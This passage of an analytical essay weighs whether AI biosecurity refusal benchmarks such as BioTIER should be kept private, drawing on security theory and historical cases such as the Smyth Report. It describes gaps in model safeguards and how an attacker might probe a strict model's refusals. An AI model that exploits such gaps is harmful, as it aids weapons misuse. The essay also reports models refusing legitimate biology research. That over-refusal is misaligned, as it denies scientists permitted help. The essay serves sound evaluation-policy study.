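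The second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025), explains how the researchers narrowed more than 7,000 candidate prompts to 1,010. The candidates came from people writing prompts online, from exercises in which participants played attackers, and from existing benchmarks. The researchers then selected for "uplift diagnosticity", keeping prompts that a person couldn't easily answer with an ordinary search. This makes the test better, but it probably also makes the list more sensitive, because readers no longer have to guess which questions are hard to answer.

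The third paper is *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025). It argues that because the benchmark has no reference answers, the hazard is low enough to include real high-risk bacteria, where many other benchmarks use safer stand-ins. That seems reasonable, since the names of those bacteria are on public lists. But the paper also claims that models can't be trained on the benchmark because the correct answers aren't online, and that the information hazard is therefore "minimized". The claim about training is wrong for refusals, because developers can fine-tune a model on stock refusals without having the correct answers.

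Leaving answers out of a list also protects less when a chatbot can supply them. Fifteen experts rated an open model's replies to the benchmark. On ten-point scales, the replies averaged 7.3 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness. About 10% were accurate, complete and unsafe enough to exceed the more cautious of the researchers' two thresholds, and 1% exceeded the less cautious one. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that this model posed a fairly low risk. A better model would presumably give more dangerous answers to the same questions.

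### Banned questions and public challenges

Another way to avoid releasing hazardous questions is not to collect them. Humanity's Last Exam is a very difficult general test for AI models, organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, and Scale AI. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered experts a share of $500,000 in prizes for good questions. The rules barred questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, cyberweapons and virology under the heading "Weaponization Restrictions", and gave no further explanation.

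A ban makes sense for an exam whose organizers pay strangers to write the hardest questions they can and plan to publish most of them. Reviewing each submission for hazards would require specialists, whereas anyone can apply a ban. But a ban also excludes harmless virology questions. It also gives little indication of how dangerous CAIS thought the banned questions were, since CAIS may only have wanted to avoid sorting them.

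Companies that invite the public to test their safeguards have also disagreed about secrecy. In its February 2025 public demonstration of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic showed visitors the weapons-related questions the system was supposed to block, whereas OpenAI has required participants in its biology bug bounties to sign non-disclosure agreements.

### Sorting the reasons

These groups' reasons fall into six types, and only two of them depend on the material being dangerous.

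| Reason for withholding | Who gives it | Would it also cover harmless questions? |
|---|---|---|
| The questions are hazardous | OpenAI and Ackerman and colleagues | No |
| The attached answers are hazardous | OpenAI, for its scoring rubric | No |
| Models might train on the test | Marshall and colleagues, as a risk of sharing; CAIS, for a small private set | Yes |
| Publication could break a law or contract | Ackerman and colleagues, for some earlier experiments only | Yes, if a contract covers them |
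| The questions are commercially valuable | Nobody | Yes |
| Other researchers do the same | Wintermute and colleagues | Yes |

Of the groups discussed here, only OpenAI and Ackerman et al. say how the harm might happen. OpenAI worried about people combining answers, and Ackerman et al. worried about people following an ordered list. A critic can test both claims. For example, they could give volunteers the 117 tasks in random order and see whether the volunteers can put them back in sequence.

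A phrase such as "for safety reasons" can't be tested in that way. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI systems that assist with biology, gives this reason for keeping its red-team prompts private. (Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker.) The prompts may well be hazardous, but the study also reports that some of the AI systems it tested had substantially helped to draft them. Those systems are publicly available, so other people could probably obtain similar drafts. O'Brien and colleagues' phrase "abundance of caution" also gives a motive without describing a harm.

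Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides biology tests into public ones, private ones on dual-use capabilities and private ones on "high risk" capabilities. These labels indicate why Meta kept the tests private. Two of the high-risk tests use proxy organisms, which resemble dangerous ones but have less potential for harm. Li and colleagues used proxy questions so that they could publish, but Meta kept its proxies private, possibly because its questions come with answers and draw on detailed laboratory protocols.

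Meta's Code World Model scored lowest of four models on WMDP's public biology questions and on both versions of Meta's private knowledge test, so the public result alone would have supported the same conclusion about that model. However, the differences on the private test were mostly within the margin of error, and a more capable model could do well on the public questions but still show a weakness on the private ones.

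Legal and commercial reasons are harder to assess, because an organisation may have them without mentioning them. Ackerman and colleagues cite non-disclosure obligations, together with security concerns, for not describing some of their earlier experiments, but they don't cite such obligations for the benchmark. Several AI firms helped fund BioTIER's development, although Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no role in its content. A private test can also be worth more to a company that sells testing, because competitors can't copy it. These possible motives are a reason not to treat every private list as a judgement about hazard, although they aren't evidence that money influenced the release terms.

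### Contamination as a reason

Even people who write harmless tests worry about contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on the test questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) published 2,500 questions and kept another set private. A model that did much better on the public questions than on the private ones would probably have memorised some answers. The exam's rules had already excluded questions about weapons, so the private set was not withheld because it was hazardous.

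The exam also shows that checking for contamination requires little secrecy. Its main question set is public, and its organisers can use a small private set to detect memorised answers. Marshall and colleagues have a hold-out set for the same purpose. If contamination were their only concern, they could publish many of the other prompts and use the hold-out set to check whether models had been trained on them. The benchmark would lose some value, because a score on prompts that every developer had seen would mean less, but they could still detect contamination.

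BioTIER's access rules are better evidence of what Marshall and colleagues fear. They want AI developers to use the test before releasing their models, even though developers are the people best placed to contaminate it. The rules exclude strangers, who can't train a leading model but might misuse a question. Someone worried mainly about contamination would do roughly the opposite and run the test for developers without giving them the prompts. The rules therefore suggest that hazard is an important reason for the secrecy, though Marshall and colleagues never argue this in the paper.

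The two reasons also lead to different decisions once a test is out of date. When every new model refuses all of a benchmark's hazardous prompts, contamination no longer matters much, and an owner who was worried only about contamination could publish them. If the questions themselves are hazardous, the owner should keep them private for as long as somebody could use the answers. The plan to release the private half of FORTRESS later fits a worry about contamination, whereas Marshall and colleagues haven't announced an end date for BioTIER's restrictions.

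### The unilateralist's curse

A group that has written its own list may think publication is safe while colleagues with similar lists keep theirs private. The best general argument for deferring to those colleagues is in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which is about situations where any one of several well-meaning people can, by acting alone, affect everybody.

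Suppose ten groups have written much the same list, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group studies the matter carefully, but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they make their decisions independently, the chance that the list comes out is:

P(at least one publishes) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Each group is right nine times out of ten, but the list will probably be released anyway, even if no group is reckless. The most optimistic group effectively makes the decision, and it is also the group most likely to have underestimated the danger. To bring the overall risk back down to 10%, each group would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1%.

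Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The groups can discuss their evidence and decide together. If they can't talk, each can demand a stronger case for acting than it would if it were the only one able to act. They can also follow the decision of an institution or of the group as a whole. The best remedy depends on the cost of wrongly keeping a useful list private, which the calculation above leaves out. Suppose that each group also has a 10% chance of wrongly withholding a list that would do more good than harm:

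| Rule | Chance that a harmful list comes out | Chance that a useful list comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 65% | Almost 100% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 35% |

Giving the most cautious group a veto prevents nearly all harmful releases, but it also blocks about two-thirds of the useful ones. A majority vote does well on both counts. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good argument for consulting colleagues but a weaker one for always following the most worried of them. A veto might still be right if a harmful release would be far worse than a missed benefit, especially because a group can't undo publication but can still release a withheld list later.

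### How deference can entrench secrecy

The majority vote does so well in the example because the ten judgements are independent. The same people work on several projects in this field, so its judgements often aren't independent. Seth Donoughe is an author of both BioTIER and *ABC-Bench*, and Harmon Bhasin is an author of both *ABC-Bench* and BioSecBench-Refusal. Frontier Design Group worked on the bacterial benchmark and on two of Meta's private tests. These people may be right, and there are few specialists to choose from. But if they share a mistaken assumption, agreement among their projects won't correct it.

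Following custom makes the problem worse. Suppose the first group withholds its list after carefully reviewing the hazard, the second follows the first, and the third cites the accepted practice of the other two. A fourth group sees three cautious colleagues, although only one of them examined the hazard. If the first group had instead withheld its list to prevent contamination, none of the three would have examined the hazard. Wintermute and colleagues may have made their own assessment, but a reader can't tell whether they did from a reference to accepted practice.

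Secrecy also makes an error harder to discover. Publishing a harmless list gives others a chance to see that it was harmless, but withholding it produces no such evidence, and the longer everybody withholds, the more natural it seems. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg raise a related doubt about their own principle. They acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents their contemporaries disapproved of, so it isn't clear that the world would have done better if everyone had always conformed.

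The argument for deference also weakens once a comparable list is public, because withholding another then achieves little. Anyone can already read WMDP's biology questions, for example. The argument is stronger for kinds of material that no group has released, such as the 122 questions that Li and colleagues removed or the ordered tasks of the bacterial benchmark.

A group deciding whether to publish should therefore give more weight to researchers who have examined the hazard than to those who have said nothing about it. Ackerman and colleagues reported the outcome of their hazard review, but not the reasoning behind each deletion. They could probably publish more of that reasoning without publishing the tasks, for instance by saying whether the reviewers were worried about the order, the level of detail or the choice of subjects. Other groups could then check whether the same worry applied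 to their own lists.

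## Is withholding the questions security through obscurity?

A group that withholds its questions may be accused of "security through obscurity", even if it explains its caution in detail. In computer security, the phrase is a pejorative for relying on secrecy about how a defence works or where it is weak. The objection is that hiding the questions doesn't make a chatbot safer or a pathogen harder to obtain. This objection is strong when a list shows where safeguards fail, but much weaker when the questions themselves are dangerous.

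### Kerckhoffs's principle

In an 1883 paper on military ciphers, the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should protect a message even if the enemy knows everything about the cipher except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". He thought designers should assume that their opponents will immediately learn every detail of a new system.

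A combination lock on a bicycle follows the principle. Anyone can buy the same lock and take it apart, but a four-digit lock still has 10,000 possible codes, and a thief who tries them in random order needs about 5,000 attempts on average. A fifth digit raises that average to about 50,000. Nobody can calculate how long a thief will take to find a spare key hidden under a flowerpot.

*Security by Obscurity*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives this as one of two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a mechanism. The other is that keys are easy to vary. A cyclist who suspects somebody has seen their lock's code can change it, and the leak doesn't affect anyone else's lock. If a lock's safety depends on a secret mechanism, one leak exposes every lock of that model.

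The principle allows secrets, but they should be chosen carefully. CITP's example of an unavoidable bad secret is the route of a troopship. An army can't protect a ship the way encryption protects a message, so it has to hide the route. The owners of a private prompt set should therefore ask whether they have anything better than secrecy to rely on.

### What a private prompt set hides

Keeping a prompt set private can hide dangerous content, the contents of a test, and the location of gaps in safeguards. The principle against security through obscurity applies differently to each.

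| Secret | Can the owner replace it after a leak? | Can an attacker find it by cheap trial and error? | Could publication lead to a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | No | Seldom, if it takes laboratory work | Rarely, and slowly |
| Contents of a test | Yes, by writing new questions | No | Yes, if the questions contain mistakes |
| Gaps in safeguards | Only by closing the gaps | Often, by asking chatbots | Yes, through retraining or better classifiers |

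Kerckhoffs was writing about defences, not facts about pathogens. A software maker can fix a reported flaw and send the patch to millions of computers, but nobody can patch the human immune system. Bengio and colleagues list biological defences including broad-spectrum antivirals, measures to reduce indoor transmission of disease, better surveillance and screening of DNA orders. Most of these would take years to put in place, and few of the people working on them need a public list of an attacker's questions.

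SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that attackers are slower in biology too, because they have to acquire materials and work through laboratory procedures. A leaked biological question is therefore less immediately useful than a leaked software flaw. But an attacker without the question may also take much longer to discover what he would have learned from it, so keeping it secret may be useful for longer.

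Dangerous content is still a poor secret by CITP's standards. Its owner can't change it after a leak, and nobody can calculate how long another specialist or a chatbot will take to come up with the same question. It resembles the troopship's route, which the army hides because it has no better option. Anyone who holds a list of such questions should expect them to become known eventually and shouldn't rely on secrecy instead of screening DNA orders.

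The contents of a test are much more like a key. Marshall and colleagues published BioTIER's method, scoring rules and themes but kept the prompts private, which is roughly the division Kerckhoffs recommended. If the prompts leaked, the team could write new ones and compare models' scores on both sets to estimate the damage. This would be expensive, but tests of this kind become less useful over time anyway. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described biology benchmarks. A year later, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative.

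Unlike a key, which is a random number and only has to be hard to guess, a test question also has to be checked for mistakes. An ambiguous or mislabelled question can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

Critics of obscurity are concerned about gaps in safeguards. If a chatbot refuses questions about one dangerous subject but answers questions about another, keeping quiet about the gap doesn't close it, and anyone who wants to know about the second subject can discover the gap by asking.

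### When disclosure helps defenders

Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous slogan of the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to reconcile them in an article in 2004. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire named the four combinations:

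| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack calls the model "semi-mathematical" because its variables are "high" or "low" rather than numbers. One variable, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. A hidden defence may surprise the first soldiers who attack a base, but it is much less useful in software, where an attacker can try again a minute later and learn from every attempt.

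Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of revealing a hidden weakness. The chance of finding it within n attempts is:

P(found) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

After 100 attempts, the chance of discovering the secret is 87%. If each attempt is a one-minute message to a chatbot, the secret will probably last less than two hours. If each attempt takes a month of laboratory work, 100 of them take more than eight years. The same secret can therefore be nearly worthless in one setting and valuable in the other. Swire made a similar point to programmers on the Full Disclosure mailing list, where he described his article as being about how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography.

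Dangerous biological content mostly belongs in Swire's military category. Test questions fit his model less well, because the attackers in it want to break in, while examiners often worry about developers who want a better score. If the questions are harmless and contamination is under control, publishing them looks like the open-source case.

Gaps in safeguards belong under information sharing, since both attackers and defenders can use them. Whether secrecy helps in these cases depends partly on who the defenders are. Secrecy suits an army because it can identify its own people and order them to improve a defence. Swire thought disclosure did more good when there were many third-party users, no chain of command and no way to inform only the friendly users.

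AI developers fall between these extremes. The largest companies are few and easy to contact, but SecureBio can't order them to fix anything. SecureBio doesn't know most of the many people who download and adapt open-weight models, so a private warning wouldn't reach them.

### The theme that most models answered

BioTIER provides a real case, a hazardous theme that Marshall and colleagues identified only by a code. The theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models, all Claude models, answered when they should have refused. Other models had the same gap, and 36 of the 52 in the study answered every prompt in the theme.

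The subject's name would probably be of little use to someone using the most permissive models, since they answer nearly everything. It would be more useful to someone who wanted the better answers of a strict and capable model. He could look for the gap in its refusals himself, but a long series of refused requests carries some risk, because companies can detect and block suspicious accounts, as Bengio and colleagues describe for cyberattacks. Publishing the name would spare him that risk. He would also learn that specialists consider the subject among the most dangerous in biology, which is an attention hazard even if he never uses a chatbot.

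One argument for publishing is that a small developer who has never heard from SecureBio can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. Publicity also puts pressure on large companies, because customers and governments can ask whether a company has dealt with the theme only if they know what it is. The gap should also be fixable, perhaps within weeks. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on BioTIER's hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no change in its handling of harmless ones. By July, nearly all of its refusals came from a filter outside the model, which suggests that a company can make a large change quickly.

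Outsiders who saw the prompts might also find that there is less to fix than it seems. If most models answer prompts in a theme that specialists consider potentially catastrophic, either the developers have overlooked the subject or the specialists have overrated it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses nearly a quarter of BioTIER's harmless prompts, so it is odd that it answers many of the prompts in this theme. Perhaps they sound harmless but aren't. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that judging risk is partly subjective and that "edge cases may persist", although they don't apply this to the theme. Nobody without access to the prompts can tell which explanation is right.

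An obvious compromise is to tell the developers privately, give them time to respond and publish the name later. Marshall and colleagues don't say whether they told anyone. A developer could still find the theme without a warning by running BioTIER on a new model. SecureBio also tests unreleased models for OpenAI, so it had an easy way to tell at least one developer.

Nothing in the July results suggests that a developer had acted on a warning by then. Claude Opus 4.8 still refused about 95% of the hazardous prompts, the same as in May. If its developer had fixed the gap that caused nearly half of its wrong answers, that figure should have risen noticeably. Gemini did improve, but across many themes. But the team had first tested Claude Opus 4.8 only five weeks earlier and hadn't yet published its findings, and the results don't cover what happened afterwards.

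Withholding the name seems reasonable for a few months, while developers have a chance to respond. It becomes harder to defend after that, because the developers who can be reached privately will have had time to act and attackers can keep probing. Copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded may never be fixed, so waiting until every model is safe could mean never publishing the name. Marshall and colleagues could also say whether and when they notified the ten developers without revealing anything about the theme.

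### Risk claims that outsiders can't check

Researchers outside the companies complained about secret evidence well before BioTIER. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued against openly releasing some highly capable models. 1a3orn proposed that such an argument needs, at minimum, evidence that chatbots provide information people can't easily get elsewhere and evidence that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons.

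1a3orn thought none of the citations met this standard. The best were statements from Anthropic, which reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work, and that the effect was probably small but growing. It didn't publish the data or explain what "small" meant. Readers couldn't tell whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information without a chatbot.

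Some of *Propaganda or Science* is out of date, since models have improved a great deal and researchers have now run controlled trials with novices. Readers also objected in the comments that the policy paper was mainly about future models, and 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the distinction between current and future models. The essay's complaint about evidence doesn't depend on that distinction, though, because a forecast about a future model is even harder to assess when the results behind it are private.

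Ho and Berg made a similar complaint in 2025, after examining what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%. Stating the maximum score seems unlikely to help a terrorist. Ho and Berg accept that information hazards explain some of the secrecy but doubt that they explain all of it, and note that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities. In a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire added that an organisation may also keep a secret because secrecy helps it compete in the market.

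Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting evidence gap more neutrally. Studying whether AI helps people make weapons may break national security laws or treaties, so researchers often test harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments classify much of the relevant data, and companies report their results in varying detail or withhold them. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues also found the research limited in its methods and transparency.

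Publishing the questions would close only part of this gap. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far benchmark scores fall short of estimating real danger, and they would fall just as short if every prompt were public. Much of the information that 1a3orn and Ho and Berg wanted was also less sensitive than the questions. A company can describe its control group, scoring scale and testing method while keeping every prompt private.

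### Costs to small developers and to the tests themselves

Small developers have a more direct need for the prompts. The best open-weight model in the BioTIER study refused only 47.1% of the hazardous ones. Adding a ready-made classifier may not help much. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, one freely available classifier let through 88% of routine research but caught only 9% of threats. Another caught 76% of threats but blocked 55% of legitimate research. To do better, a developer would need realistic examples of both hazardous and legitimate requests.

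Secrecy may not have caused these results. Some open developers may not have tried very hard, and a small classifier trained on prompts from public databases can do well, at least on similar prompts. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which reduces the benefit of training it on a specialist's list. Secrecy more clearly disadvantages companies that run their models on their own computers but are too small or too new to have a relationship with SecureBio.

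Scientists can lose help with legitimate work when developers draw the boundary badly. Turner asked a large group of Claude agents to check the facts in his review, and the work went well until the subject matter began to trigger refusals. Nearly all the other models he tried also refused, so he finished the checking by hand. A public collection of legitimate biosecurity requests might help developers avoid this. BioTIER's harmless prompts would be an obvious start, and the argument about dangerous content gives little reason to withhold them.

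Mistakes in private questions are also less likely to be found. Ho and Berg could criticise the public test ProtocolQA because they knew how it was made. Its designers introduced artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg objected that the errors might not resemble real ones, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They could say much less about the companies' private tests, which may have worse problems.

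Two of the private refusal benchmarks give results that are hard to reconcile. Most models answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but AI agents often refused the legitimate research tasks from Wintermute and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the research tasks are more detailed, and someone with both sets of prompts could check this in an afternoon.

### Replies from the people who keep the secrets

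In the comments on 1a3orn's essay, a SecureBio employee argued that critics were ignoring information hazards. The employee wrote that people who work on biological risk have formed their views from a mix of evidence they can share and evidence they can't. The employee also conceded that someone who has misinterpreted a secret example is still wrong, and that outsiders can't correct the mistake.

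1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for new laws on the basis of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach", and should make its public reasoning easy to follow, say what evidence would change its mind, and pay trusted opponents to work with it. This standard is sensible and doesn't require anyone to publish a dangerous question. It is more demanding for a group that wants to restrict what others may release than for one that only wants to keep its own test private.

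The people who keep tests private have since become more open about results. SecureBio now publishes all of its evaluation scores on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is an industry proposal for deciding how much detail to report. Outsiders can use public scores to notice when a model suddenly changes or a company falls behind, but they can't use them to find a bad question, because a score calculated from mislabelled prompts looks the same as any other.

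Gated access allows more scrutiny, since a vetted critic can read the questions. BioTIER's access rules would probably admit a university laboratory that already works on AI safety, but perhaps not a sceptic from another discipline or a new open-source developer. The owner also chooses who may examine its work, and could unintentionally exclude its harshest critics.

Wider access also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation with a copy independently has, to take an invented figure, a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, five organisations have about a 5% chance of at least one leak that year. Fifty have a 39% chance, which rises to 92% over five years. An owner who shares a list widely should probably not count on keeping it secret for long. The owner could reduce the risk by having critics read the prompts on its premises or computers without taking a copy.

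A second team can independently replicate a study without seeing its questions by writing its own prompts on the same subjects and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *RefusalBench* because they found no shared evidence for comparing how models treat legitimate biology requests. They wrote 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group share a task and differ only in their level of biological risk, which makes differences in refusals easier to interpret.

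If two teams get the same result, it probably doesn't depend on one team's odd wording. Someone has to compare the questions to find out why results differ, as they seem to between BioTIER and the benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues. Replication is also expensive when it requires specialists, and it works best if the second team hasn't borrowed the first team's assumptions about what is dangerous. That independence is difficult to achieve in a field where the same few people work on several benchmarks.

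Owners could make replication easier by publishing the results for each prompt under a random number. Ellison and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty from who gets it right. A similar analysis of refusals could find prompts that the strictest models answer and the most permissive ones refuse. These prompts may be badly written or wrongly labelled. An outside critic could then ask to see ten suspicious prompts instead of all 398. The owner would still have to agree, and to make sure the numbers didn't reveal which subjects the safeguards miss.

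## What happened when earlier lists and warnings were published or kept secret?

Both sides of the disclosure debate are predicting what an attacker would do with a list of questions. The closest evidence comes from cases where someone publicly pointed out a danger without giving instructions.

These cases can show some of the harm that publicity has done, but almost none of the harm that secrecy has prevented. Someone who gets a bad idea from a published warning may write a memo that turns up years later, but if secrecy keeps him from having the idea, there is no memo to find.

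### Al-Qaeda and its enemies' warnings

After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul that the seller claimed were stolen from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The files included a message to Atef dated April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, another al-Qaeda leader, which Pita and Gunaratna quote in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make from available materials.

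Evidence of an attention hazard, the risk that pointing to a danger leads a malicious person to consider it, is rarely this direct. But Zawahiri's message is one man's account of a decision that probably had several causes. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who in 1997 held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to devastate Washington. Osama bin Laden had also called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch (2026) describes al-Qaeda's work on them as the result of a longstanding ambition.

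These accounts are compatible. Al-Qaeda's leaders may already have wanted a weapon that could kill thousands, then turned to biology partly because American officials kept warning about it.

The book also led Zawahiri to scientific articles and other books, and he asked Atef to find someone who could get them. But he thought that looking for a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed.

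According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, the programme began the next month with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. The specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, travelled to Europe but couldn't obtain a dangerous strain, and he complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, who had a bachelor's degree, took over and worked in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory.

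The warnings may therefore have helped to start a programme, but it didn't produce a weapon. Ahmed was a trained microbiologist, so a list of expert questions would probably have done little to remove the obstacles he faced. The programme might still have gone further without the invasion, since a US commission concluded in 2005 that it had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had estimated.

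According to Zawahiri, the enemy kept saying that the weapons were easy to make. Ahmed's experience suggests that this claim was misleading, but it may have been the most encouraging part of the warnings. A list of technical questions usually doesn't include such a claim, and it might lead a beginner to conclude that the work is hard. A newspaper article about chatbots that help novices make weapons is probably closer to the warnings Zawahiri described.

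### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released an official history of the atomic bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report, as it became known, described which approaches to the bomb the project had pursued but left out most of the engineering.

Smyth wanted to publish the Smyth Report because he thought citizens could make sensible decisions about nuclear policy only if they were informed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted it published to set an official limit on what the project's many workers could say. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that Groves asked for more names in the text, because scientists who felt cheated of credit might give away secrets while claiming it.

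Smyth and the security editors agreed on a rule for what to include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to meet one of three further conditions:

- Competent scientists already knew it or could work it out.
- It had no real bearing on making a bomb.
- A team of 15 could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

This rule kept the basic physics in the report but excluded the metallurgy, much of the chemistry and the most important design work. Wellerstein concludes that the report omits more than it reveals.

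In a later article, Wellerstein explains that Groves worried about details and expected newspapers to reveal the big picture anyway. Some critics thought he was protecting the wrong things, because the big picture would show others which approach to take, and they would discover the details along the way. People who worry about question lists similarly argue that choosing what to work on is a large part of the problem.

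The Soviet government evidently found the Smyth Report useful. It published about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation in January 1946, and Soviet scientists sometimes consulted the report when they got stuck. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French nuclear programme, later called its details invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because they showed which approaches could succeed. He still thought publishing it was wise on balance, because complete silence would have led to leaks.

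In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth reconsidered the decision to publish. He thought the "great disclosure" was the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed that a bomb could be made. He considered it "quite impossible to estimate" how much other countries had gained from American publications or from spying. But he thought neither had mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. He also pointed out that the US had released no official information about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had built one quickly.

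Smyth was defending his own work, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. The hydrogen bomb is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows how long the Soviet Union would have taken to build one if it had had a published history to consult. But Smyth had a good case for the benefits of publication. In 1946 Congress debated whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy, and it is hard to see how it could have done so openly if the project had stayed secret.

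One sentence in the first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly prevented the plutonium reactors at Hanford from operating. Smyth indicated the general type of problem but not its exact cause, which he still counted among the undisclosed secrets in 1962. The sentence revealed a point of failure without fully explaining it, much as an expert's question like "Why did the reactors nearly fail?" would have done.

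Somebody cut the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published a month later. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version includes the sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that a Soviet expert had studied the text in great detail. Wellerstein cites this as an example of how trying to hide something can draw attention to it.

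The translation shows that somebody noticed the sentence, but not that the sentence saved the Soviet project any time. The deletion was also inconsistent. One of Wellerstein's readers compared several copies and found the sentence in the 1945 British edition and a 1947 American government reprint. Still, the episode is a good reason to review a list carefully before publishing it, because anyone who has the first version can see what the second leaves out.

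The Smyth Report is stronger evidence that selection is valuable than that refusal sets are dangerous. Smyth was describing a project that had just succeeded, so his readers could be confident that the right approach was among those he named. Readers of a refusal set have no such assurance. The Soviet Union also had spies, trained physicists and the resources of a state, so its experience shows little about what a novice could do with a list.

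### The seven experiments of concern

A published list of dangerous subjects is a closer match to a refusal set's taxonomy. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2003), a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that it thought experts should review before anyone carried them out or published them in full. They include work that would defeat vaccines or drugs, make a microbe more harmful or contagious, or help it escape detection. The entries are short and general, though the committee added an example or two to each.

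The committee could hardly have kept the list secret, because it wanted researchers to check their own plans against it. Scientists would state on a form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes, and a biosafety committee at their institution would then review it. About 400 of these biosafety committees were already registered with the government. A refusal set needs fewer readers, because only the people who train and test models have to see the prompts.

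The National Academies committee also chose experiments that were already feasible or likely to be soon. Some had been part of past weapons programmes, so a well-informed attacker would have learned little from the list. The committee accepted that identifying these concerns would not stop a determined attacker. It didn't want officials to treat the seven classes as a category of "sensitive but unclassified" research, because it feared that vague restrictions would drive scientists away from biodefence. It judged this a greater danger at the time than accidentally publishing a harmful result.

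Scientists and journals went on to flag very little. Rappert (2014), in *Why has not there been more research of concern?*, collected figures from several organisations that reviewed research for possible misuse:

| Organisation | Period | What it reviewed | What it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology | After 2003 | A sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3 for extra security review |
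| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 as potentially dual-use, with none rejected for that reason |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2, both turned down on scientific merit |

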